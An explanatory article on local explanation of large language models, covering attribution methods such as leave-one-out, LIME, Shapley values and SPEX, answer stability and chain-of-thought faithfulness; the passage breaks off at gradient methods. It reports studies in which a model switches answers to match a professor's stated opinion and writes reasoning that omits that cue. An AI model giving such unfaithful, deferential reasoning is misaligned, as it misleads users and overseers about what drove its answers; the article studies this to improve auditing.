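# Explaining Large Language Models: Word Influence, Answer Stability and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness

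## What an explanation of a model's answer has to show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about homework, medicine, law and money. When an answer matters, the user may want to know why the model gave that answer and not another. Nobody can look the reason up, because the model computes its answer by multiplying and adding billions of numbers, and no programmer wrote a rule for the case.

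*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model works overall, from local explanations, which describe why it produced a particular output for a given input. A user who asks why the model picked option B wants a local explanation.

### From prompt to answer

Software splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The" is usually a single token, while a rare word such as "Mississippian" may take several. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, trace this idea to statistical models that predicted a word from the few words before it and became unmanageable when the context grew long. Most current models use a newer design,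 the Transformer, in which the internal representation of each token becomes a weighted sum over the tokens of the sequence. Any word in the prompt can therefore affect the answer, and finding the ones that did takes work.

The last step of the network produces a score *z* for each token, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

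Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "A" with a score of 2 and "B" with a score of 1. At *T* = 1, A has a probability of 0.73 and B has 0.27. At *T* = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and as *T* approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1. Software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers.

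The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens, the log-probability is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

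A model can also write out reasoning before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought (CoT). In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), John has 5 apples and gives 2 to Jane. Instead of printing "3" at once, the model writes that John starts with 5, that 5 − 2 = 3, and that he has 3 left. These steps are ordinary tokens, sampled like any others. Once written, they become part of the text the model uses to compute the next token, so the line "5 − 2 = 3" can help to produce the final "3". But nothing in the procedure forces the answer to follow from the steps. The answer could have been determined before the model wrote any steps, in which case they had no effect on it.

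A few years ago, models wrote a chain of thought mainly when a user asked for one with a phrase like "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is trained, typically by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards successful outputs. According to OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models*, the company's models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem.

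### A professor's opinion

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives a simple example. A multiple-choice question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The options include A, Mississippian, which is correct, and B, Hohokam. The model answers A, but when the experimenters add "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" before the question, it answers B.

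Chua and Evans give two model responses that answer B. In one, the model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it will respect the professor's choice of Hohokam. In the other, it doesn't mention the professor and writes that the answer is B because the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds and were known for growing maize and squash.

An explanation of such an answer has to show whether the words about the professor influenced it. It also has to show whether the answer would stay the same if the prompt were reworded, for example to "According to a professor at Stanford, B is right", or if the options were in another order. Finally, it has to show whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

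Word influence, answer stability and chain-of-thought faithfulness do not always go together. Suppose a prompt asks what the temple-mound builders ate and adds a sentence saying that a professor favours B, and the model answers B. The model might have picked B anyway, in which case a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor leaves out nothing that changed the answer. The sentence might have made B more likely without changing the answer. Or it might change the answer under one wording of the prompt but not under a very similar one, so that an explanation that is right for the first prompt is wrong for the second. Influence and instability can also overlap. What the builders ate does not depend on anybody's opinion, so if adding the professor's sentence changes the answer, the change shows both that the sentence had influence and that the answer was unstable.

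### Convincing and false

The second response reads like a line from a textbook. Someone who knows little about American archaeology would probably accept it and be misled about where the answer came from. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The textbook response is plausible but unfaithful. The response that defers to the professor is less impressive as an argument, since it gives up the better answer because of the professor's title, but it names something that did change the output.

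An unfaithful explanation can be factually correct. Suppose the professor had favoured the correct option, A, and the model had switched from B to A because of him. A chain of thought about Mississippian mounds and maize could then be accurate about the archaeology but still give a false account of why the model chose A.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

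Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. If people understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Raters compare the explanation with what they would have thought themselves, so their ratings measure plausibility. Testing whether people work better with the explanations than without them does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights revealed nothing about how the model reached its answers.

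The same difficulty applies to explanations that models write about themselves. Agarwal and Lakkaraju's group point out that there are no known true explanations to compare them with, and argue that the way developers train language models favours plausibility over faithfulness. This may be because the people who rate responses see the text but not the computation.

An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful. If a person can read it, it is far shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves out information and will not match the computation on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. That seems right, but researchers still have to decide how to measure the degree.

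### Change something and compare

Because inspection by eye is not enough, most methods rely on experiment. The researcher makes a deliberate change, called a perturbation, runs the model again, and checks whether the answer changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of parts of the input, and connects the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Under Mill's method, if two cases differ in only one respect and their outcomes differ, that respect is the cause or part of the cause. The question with the professor and the question without him are two such cases.

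The comparison needs a measure of the output. The crudest is the letter the model picks, and a finer one is the log-probability of a particular letter. Suppose the scores without the professor are 2 for A and 1 for B, as before, and his sentence changes them to 1.5 and 2. The probability of B rises from 0.27 to 0.62, and its log-probability rises by 0.84, from −1.31 to −0.47. If the probability of B had risen only to 0.45, A would still have been the most probable answer, and someone looking only at the letters at temperature zero would have concluded that the professor made no difference.

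Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies or grades another model's text, to evaluate a paragraph of reasoning. If a detector gives each case a score, as a program meant to flag unfaithful reasoning might, they usually measure its performance by AUROC. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

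An explanation also has to specify how the prompt was changed, because different changes test different claims. Deleting the professor's sentence compares the model's answers with and without his opinion. Making him favour A shows whether the model follows the letter he names. Replacing him with a passer-by shows whether his standing matters. Deleting only the word "thinks" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the bad grammar and not the missing word.

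Finally, an explanation needs a comparison in which the prompt stays the same. If the model sometimes switches from A to B when given the identical prompt twice, a switch after adding the professor's sentence is weak evidence by itself that the sentence caused it. Chua and Evans therefore study only cues that change the model's answer more often than it changes without a cue.

This operation can be used to study all three questions about the answer, but the same outcome can mean different things. A changed answer identifies an influential word when a researcher deletes that word, but it counts as a failure of the model when a researcher testing stability rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. To test the written reasoning, a researcher can change the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions the change, or edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes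 accordingly. None of these comparisons reveals the whole mechanism. The model could have switched to B because it gives weight to expert opinion or because it copies the last letter it was shown.

### What the experimenter can see

How much of this a researcher can do depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an ordinary ChatGPT user has this access. A researcher who sees only the output text can still delete or reword parts of the prompt and compare the answers. They can also estimate an answer's probability by running the same prompt many times, which is slow and costs money but works on any model. If 27 runs out of 100 end in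 B, the probability of B is about 0.27, give or take 4 or 5 percentage points.

Access to log-probabilities is one of the many intermediate forms of access that Casper and colleagues call grey-box. With log-probabilities, a single run gives a number that would otherwise take hundreds of runs to estimate, and small changes in that number become visible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places them in the second of its access levels for outside evaluators, together with control over the sampling procedure and the right to fine-tune the model (train it further).

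There is a complication with chains of thought. The log-probability of "B" at the end of a response depends on the reasoning that the model happened to write in that run. The overall probability is a sum over every chain of thought *c* that it might have written:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(B \mid x, c)$$

If the professor's sentence works by changing the reasoning, its effect is in the first factor, the probability of the reasoning chain, and the final token may have a probability near 1 with or without the sentence. There are too many possible chains to sum over, so even with log-probabilities one has to sample many runs to estimate the effect.

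White-box access lets a researcher inspect a model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the intermediate results for a given input) and its gradients, which give the rate at which the output would change with a very small change to each number in the input. A gradient method can compute this sensitivity for all the tokens of a prompt at once, whereas a black-box method has to delete them in turn. A researcher can also overwrite activations to see how the answer changes, or examine what information they contain. Casper and colleagues describe a case similar to the professor's, in which an auditor tests whether a model panders to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user said he was conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails,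 that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

Researchers disagree about how well a model's answers can be explained without access to its internals. Casper and colleagues hold that explanations from black-box methods are often misleading and can miss the causal link between input and output. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the indispensable minimum because it undeniably shows the system's behaviour, while evidence from other sources is less conclusive. They grant that black-box access is not always enough. The two positions are compatible for local explanation. Anyone can establish by querying the model that it answers B when the professor speaks. Explaining why it does so is harder, and the activations may help.

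With the best-known commercial models, researchers often don't have this choice. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them with the reasoning effort set to "none". These are users' reports, and such settings change.

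The reasoning text is also unavailable. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning tokens of the models it hosts, only a summary on request. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, Claude users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Anthropic also keeps the full reasoning encrypted between turns and ignores any text a user puts into an empty reasoning field, so an outsider cannot edit the reasoning there and observe the effect. If a summary doesn't mention the professor, the summarising model may have left that detail out. Models with published weights avoid this problem. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss outputs its raw chain of thought in a separate channel from the final answer.

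## Finding influential words by removing them

Deleting the professor's sentence from the temple-mound question shows whether the sentence influenced the answer, but not which of its words were responsible or how their influence compares with that of "maize" and "squash" in the question itself. Attribution methods let a reader compare words by giving each one a number, its attribution score. The simplest methods remove words and run the model again.

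### Leave-one-out

The most basic version is leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or ablation. The researcher first fixes the answer to explain, say "B", and records its log-probability given the full prompt. Then they remove one word, record the log-probability of the same answer again, and take the difference. They put the word back and repeat the procedure with the next one. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a word *i*, the score is

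$$a_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \text{ without } i)$$

Suppose the log-probability of B is −0.47 with the professor's sentence in place, as in the earlier example. If it falls to −0.60 without "Stanford" and to −1.25 without the letter "B", the two words score 0.13 and 0.78. A negative score would mean the word made B less probable.

The answer being scored must stay the same as words are removed. If the model switches to a different answer when a word is missing, that answer's log-probability can't be compared with the original's, so the software supplies the original answer and measures its probability instead of letting the model generate a new one. Captum, a widely used attribution library, uses log-probability by default and lets the user supply the answer, as described in its documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*. This can be an answer the model would not have chosen.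 In an example from the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the prompt is "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and the model's most probable next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of 36%. The same method could show which words raised or lowered the probability of "Yes".

A prompt of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

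### What to put in the gap

A word can be removed in several ways. Deleting it moves every later word forward by one position and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Masking replaces it with a neutral marker, and substitution replaces it with another real word. Researchers with white-box access can also leave the word in place and prevent the rest of the network from using it, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does by blocking attention to the token.

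All of these can produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score then attributes the effect of the strange prompt to the missing word. *OmniTrace* (2026) measured this. Replacing every token of a passage with the same average embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the network) lowered the log-probability of the output by 1.70 per token, whichever passage was hidden. Blank tokens lowered it by 0.03. A fall of 1.70 divides the probability by more than five, so a test with the average embedding would have measured the damage done by the filler. For video and audio, however, the two fillers gave nearly the same results.

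*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) favours replacing the word with a dedicated mask token, so that "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a [MASK] hand", on the grounds that this removes the word's meaning without introducing artifacts. This is plausible for models like BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words, but less clear for chat models, which were mostly trained to continue ordinary text and may treat "[MASK]" as an unusual string.

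Substitution keeps the sentence natural but changes what the score measures. If a researcher replaces "Stanford" with "Harvard", the score compares two famous universities and will probably be near zero, even if the model would have ignored a professor whose university wasn't named. Deleting the word compares a Stanford professor with an unspecified one. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes the same trade-off in an example that replaces place names with other place names. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution, a method called ReAGent draws plausible substitutes from another language model so that researchers don't have to pick them by hand.

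No way of removing a word from a sentence is neutral, so an attribution score always depends on what replaced the word. If a word ranks first with one replacement and near the bottom with another, the ranking is probably not worth reporting.

### Two hints that do the same job

Leave-one-out also misses the influence of redundant hints, whatever filler replaces the removed text. Suppose a prompt contains two hints that the answer is B, one from the professor and one from a pasted answer key, plus a third word that slightly favours B. Let *v*(*S*) be the log-probability of B when the prompt contains only the parts in *S*, minus its log-probability when the prompt contains none of the three. In this example, *v*(*S*) is 2 if *S* contains hint 1 or hint 2 or both, plus 0.5 if it contains word 3. Removing one hint therefore changes nothing while the other remains. If B has a probability of 0.05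 with none of the three parts, it has 0.37 with just one or both hints, and 0.61 with all three parts.

The full prompt has a value of 2.5. Removing either hint leaves the value at 2.5, because the other hint is still there. Removing word 3 lowers it to 2. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for each hint and 0.5 for word 3.

Each of these results is correct for a single deletion, but ranking the words by them would wrongly suggest that only the minor word influenced the answer. Deleting both hints together would cut the probability of B from 0.61 to 0.08. Such cases are common because real prompts often repeat information.

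### Fitting a line to random deletions

The obvious remedy is to remove several words at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes random subsets and fits a simple formula to the results. It goes like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the words to keep, and build a prompt from each.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record a score, such as the log-probability of B.
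3. Give each prompt a weight, larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

In symbols, let *z*ⱼ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which words prompt *j* retains, *y*ⱼ its score and *w*ⱼ its weight. LIME looks for the constant θ₀ and the coefficients θ that minimise

$$\sum_j w_j \left(\theta_0 + \theta^\top z_j - y_j\right)^2$$

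With two hints and a word there are only eight subsets, so the fit can use all of them. With equal weights, the coefficients are 1, 1 and 0.5, and both hints get credit. If all the weight goes to the full prompt and the three single deletions, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 0.5, the same as in leave-one-out. The result therefore depends a good deal on the weighting rule, which the user chooses.

The fitted line also misses every true value. With equal weights, its constant is 0.5 and it is off by exactly 0.5 at all eight points, because a sum of separate contributions cannot express "either hint will do". A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Here it is 0.69. The coefficients alone don't show this error, so LIME scores should come with their R².

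### gSMILE, when the model returns only text

LIME needs a number for each run, but many commercial models return only text. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) drop or replace words in the prompt, let the model answer each version, and use each answer's distance from the answer to the original prompt as the number. They measure this with the Word Mover's Distance, which treats words as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together and calculates the least total movement that turns the words of one text into the words of the other.

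gSMILE then fits the same weighted line as LIME, with this distance as *y*ⱼ. The weights depend on how far the changed prompt is from the original, again in Word Mover's Distance:

$$w_j = e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}$$

Here δⱼ is the distance between the prompts, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients measure how much each word changes the text of the answer, but not the direction of the change, so a high score for "professor" would not by itself mean that the professor made the model favour B.

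Dehghani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, all from before 2025. With 32 changed versions of the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the weighted R² was about 0.7 for all three models. With 256, it fell to 0.43 for GPT-3.5, 0.24 for Llama and 0.27 for Claude. But most of their error measures improved with more prompts, so they see a trade-off and suggest that 64 to 128 prompts may be a reasonable compromise.

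The good fit at 32 may instead have been partly luck. The line has seven adjustable numbers, one for each of the six words and a constant, so with 32 data points it can fit some of the noise. Six words also have only 64 subsets, so 256 prompts must include repeats or substitutions. If the lower figures are closer to the truth, a sum over words accounts for less than half of the change in the answer. The researchers acknowledge that small edits to a prompt can change the output far more than they change the meaning, which is a problem for any straight-line approximation.

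Two other choices weaken the evidence for gSMILE. It excludes changed prompts whose answers did not differ significantly from the original, which discards evidence that some words don't matter. Its accuracy test also compares its scores with keywords that the researchers had marked as critical, such as "meaning" and "life". gSMILE did well on that test, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88, but matching what people consider important shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

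### Shapley values

LIME leaves the weighting to the user. The Shapley value derives it from a few principles. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members, and here the words are the team and the earnings are *v*. For a prompt with a set *N* of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

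The square brackets contain the rise in *v* when word *i* joins the words in *S*. If the words are added to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in *S* are already there when word *i* is added. So the Shapley value is the average rise in *v* when word *i* is added, over all possible orders.

With two hints and one word there are six orders:

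| Order of arrival | Hint 1 | Hint 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint 1, hint 2, word 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hint 1, word 3, hint 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hint 2, hint 1, word 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hint 2, word 3, hint 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Word 3, hint 1, hint 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Word 3, hint 2, hint 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **0.5** |

Whichever hint arrives first earns the whole 2, and each is first half the time.

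Four axioms pin the formula down, and no other rule satisfies them all:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total, *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Here that is 2.5.
- **Symmetry:** two words that make the same difference in every context get the same score.
- **Null player:** a word that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if *v* is the sum of two quantities, the scores for *v* are the sums of the scores for each.

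Linearity is useful for language models because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a word's scores for the separate tokens add up to its score for the whole answer. Efficiency needs a small adjustment because, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*, a model still gives an output when the prompt is empty. This means *v*(∅) need not be zero, and the scores add up to the difference between the full prompt's value and *v*(∅).

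Leave-one-out violates efficiency. In the example, its scores add up to 0.5 instead of 2.5. The total can also be too high. Naudot and colleagues give a case in which two features are worth 1 together and nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole value, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value gives each a half.

The values 0 and 1 for a hint measure different things. The 0 is the effect on the answer of deleting one hint and leaving the rest of the prompt alone, which is what a user considering that deletion wants to know. The 1 is the hint's share of the credit for an effect that either hint could have produced, which is closer to what people mean when they ask why the model answered B. But no single deletion from the full prompt lowers *v* by 1.

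The Shapley values would still be 1, 1 and 0.5 if the hints were independent and each added 1, so we can't tell from these three numbers whether deleting a hint would change anything.

Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values suit language models. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies them to financial text, relies on the axioms as a reason to trust the scores. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values lack a well-founded theory for language models, especially for open-ended text. Bau Lab advises caution with both LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), because they describe the output as a sum of contributions, which is not how transformers compute it.

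The objection from additivity seems half right. The Shapley formula works for any *v*, including the non-additive one with the redundant hints, but one number per word can't express how words depend on each other. The axioms guarantee only a fair division of *v*. If *v* comes from prompts with so many words missing that they confuse the model, the Shapley values will divide the effects of that confusion among the words.

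### Estimating Shapley values

The formula uses the value of every subset of the words. Each word is either in or out, so n words have 2ⁿ subsets. Three words have 8 subsets, twenty have 1,048,576, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many to run a language model on each.

Permutation sampling averages over a limited number of random orders. For each order, the software adds the words one by one, runs the model after every addition and records the rises. The standard error of a word's estimated score shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the example, the rise for hint 1 is either 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the standard error is 0.1 after 100 orders and 0.05 after 400. Within any one order the rises add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even with few orders.

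KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 work on SHAP, goes back to the weighted line. It uses the same regression as LIME but gives a subset *S* the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of that size. The line also has to match *v* exactly for the empty and the full prompt. With these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the software draws a sample of subsets and solves the regression for those. The weights are largest for subsets that contain very few words or nearly all of them, since these show most clearly what one word does alone or what its absence does.

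According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, useful estimates take a couple of hundred calls or more. The number grows with prompt length and with the randomness of the model's output.

That randomness can also stop the scores from adding up to the total. In an exact calculation, the value of each intermediate subset enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. If the software reruns the model each time and the model samples its answers, the two values differ and don't cancel. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the result for each subset and reusing it. But the stored result is still one random draw (or an average of a few), so a second run of the whole procedure would give different scores.

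They also examine a shortcut that slides a window along the prompt, computes Shapley values for the words inside it while keeping all the others, and averages the results across windows. A one-word window is equivalent to leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley value. The shortcut breaks efficiency and symmetry. With a two-word window, the hints in the example score 1 and 0.5, even though they are interchangeable. If they were too far apart to share a window, both would score zero.

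### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts the approach to models that return only text. The method takes the model's answer to the full prompt as a reference, then gets answers to *n* prompts that each lack one token and to a random sample of other subsets of the prompt's tokens. The value of a subset is the similarity between its answer and the reference. TokenSHAP turns each answer into a list of word counts, with less weight for common words (TF-IDF), and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when the answers share no words. A token's score is the average similarity over the subsets that contain it, minus the average over those that don't.

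Despite the name, that last step is not the Shapley formula, because it leaves out the weights. The two methods give the same result in the example of the two hints, but they can differ. Suppose an effect of size 1 appears only when three particular words are all present. Each word's Shapley value is one third. Across the eight subsets of these words, the average effect is one quarter with a given word and zero without it, so each word scores one quarter and the scores add up to only three quarters of the effect. TokenSHAP then rescales its scores, so this shortfall doesn't show in the final results.

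The sampling is a bigger practical problem. The extra subsets are a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ, so the number of model calls still grows exponentially. (The published pseudocode takes the smaller of *n* and this fraction, which would leave no extra subsets; presumably it should take the larger.) With no extra subsets, the scores rank the tokens exactly as leave-one-out would. When Horovicz and Goldshmidt varied the fraction, a few extra subsets added noise without much gain, and accuracy didn't rise above its level at lower fractions until the fraction reached about 40%. For a prompt of twenty tokens, that is more than 400,000 calls. With the number of calls a normal user could make, TokenSHAP is therefore roughly leave-one-out with a text-similarity score.

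The main experiment inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they got lower scores than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the researchers asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so 0.017 is a rough estimate of the noise. TokenSHAP's gap is only about twice that. The experiment did not include leave-one-out or LIME.

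Word overlap is also a crude measure for short answers. "The answer is A" and "The answer is B" share every word except the one that matters. When the answer is a letter, counting how often the model picks B is simpler and better.

### Words that act together

Redundant hints are one kind of interaction between words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates another with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give one score per word credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive. But neither word is positive by itself. They express praise only in combination, and masking "never" flips the model's classification to negative.

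An interaction score measures what a group of words does beyond the effects of its parts. For two words *i* and *j*, with everything else absent, it is

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the two hints, this gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. A negative score means the words are redundant, and a positive score means they have a larger effect together than their separate effects added up. Independent hints would score zero, so the interaction score distinguishes them from redundant hints, which the Shapley values did not. Fuller definitions average the score over which other words are included in the prompt.

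The difficulty is the number of possible groups. A prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five words. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that go through all the groups stop being practical at around 20 features. SPEX, their own method, handles about 1,000 by betting that only a few groups matter. It starts by rewriting *v* as a sum with one term for every group *T*:

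$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The term for *T* adds *F*(*T*) when the prompt retains an even number of the words in *T* and subtracts it when the number is odd. This is the Fourier transform for quantities that depend on on/off switches. In the example, five of the eight coefficients are not zero: 1.75 for the empty group, −0.5 for each hint, −0.25 for word 3, and −0.5 for the pair of hints. The pair's coefficient would be zero if the hints were independent. Shapley values and interaction scores can be calculated from the coefficients with simple formulas.

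To find the large coefficients without checking every group, SPEX masks words in patterns that sort the coefficients into bins. It then computes each bin's total from the model's outputs. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. When SPEX shifts the patterns, the total in such a bin either changes sign or stays the same, depending on which words the coefficient involves. The sequence of sign changes identifies those words, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and tries the remaining bins again.

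Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting formula predicts the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each text. On long inputs, its R² was up to 20% better than that of methods with one score per word. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three sentences matched the three that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer the question.

The researchers also used SPEX to examine a wrong answer. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a group of four words, made up of both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the famous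 version of the puzzle. This diagnosis is more useful, but it is only one example, and the link between the four words and the famous puzzle is the researchers' interpretation.

SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for a prompt of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of ten because it also assumes that an important group usually contains smaller important groups. In the paper's tests on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups one word smaller than an important group were important themselves. ProxySPEX masks random subsets of words, trains a small predictor made of gradient-boosted trees on the results, and computes the coefficients from it. Gradient-boosted trees are sequences of simple decision rules, each correcting the errors of those before it. They detect nested groups easily because they split on one word at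 a time.

Butler and colleagues report R² values 15 to 25% higher on average than those of a linear fit. They also mention that SHAP does worse than a linear fit, with an R² below zero. However, Shapley values aren't designed to predict the output for random subsets. In the two-hint example, adding up Shapley values predicts 1 for a prompt with one hint, but the true value is 2.

Both methods depend on their assumptions. SPEX can fail when many groups matter, and ProxySPEX can fail when a group matters but its parts don't. Both teams acknowledge that interactions are also harder to read than a list of words with scores. For example, it takes some thought to interpret a fourth-order interaction among "pull", "lever" and two occurrences of "trolley".

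### What each method costs

The table gives the number of different prompts that each method has to run.

| Method | Prompts for *n* words | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 21 | 101 |
| LIME, gSMILE | the user decides | 32 to 1,024 in the gSMILE experiments | no fixed number |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Permutation sampling, 10 orders | 10(*n* − 1) + 2 | 192 | 992 |
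| KernelSHAP | the user decides | typically hundreds | hundreds or more |
| TokenSHAP, 10% of subsets | about 0.1 × 2ⁿ | about 105,000 | about 10²⁹ |
| SPEX | proportional to log *n* | over 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* | 173 to 691 | 1,329 to 5,315 |

SPEX seems to need a lot of computation for short prompts, but going from 100 words to 1,000 increases it by only half. SPEX also chooses all its masking patterns in advance, so the runs can take place in parallel.

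The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to divide the prompt into larger pieces than words, such as sentences. A prompt of 100 words may have only six sentences. Computing exact Shapley values for six sentences takes 64 runs, fewer than leave-one-out takes for 100 words. A researcher can then split only the influential sentences into smaller pieces.

The amount of computation depends more on the type of model access than on the choice of method. The table covers the case where one run yields a log-probability. With text-only access and 100 runs per prompt, leave-one-out on 100 words takes 10,100 calls, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in each.

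## Finding influential words from gradients, relevance scores and attention

With white-box access, the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of words. One forward pass through the network computes the answer's score, and one backward pass, as in training, computes the gradients for the whole prompt.

### Gradient times input

Let *e*ᵢ be the embedding of token *i*, the list of numbers that represents it, and let *f* be the quantity to explain, such as the score *z* of "B" before the softmax. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

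$$a_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

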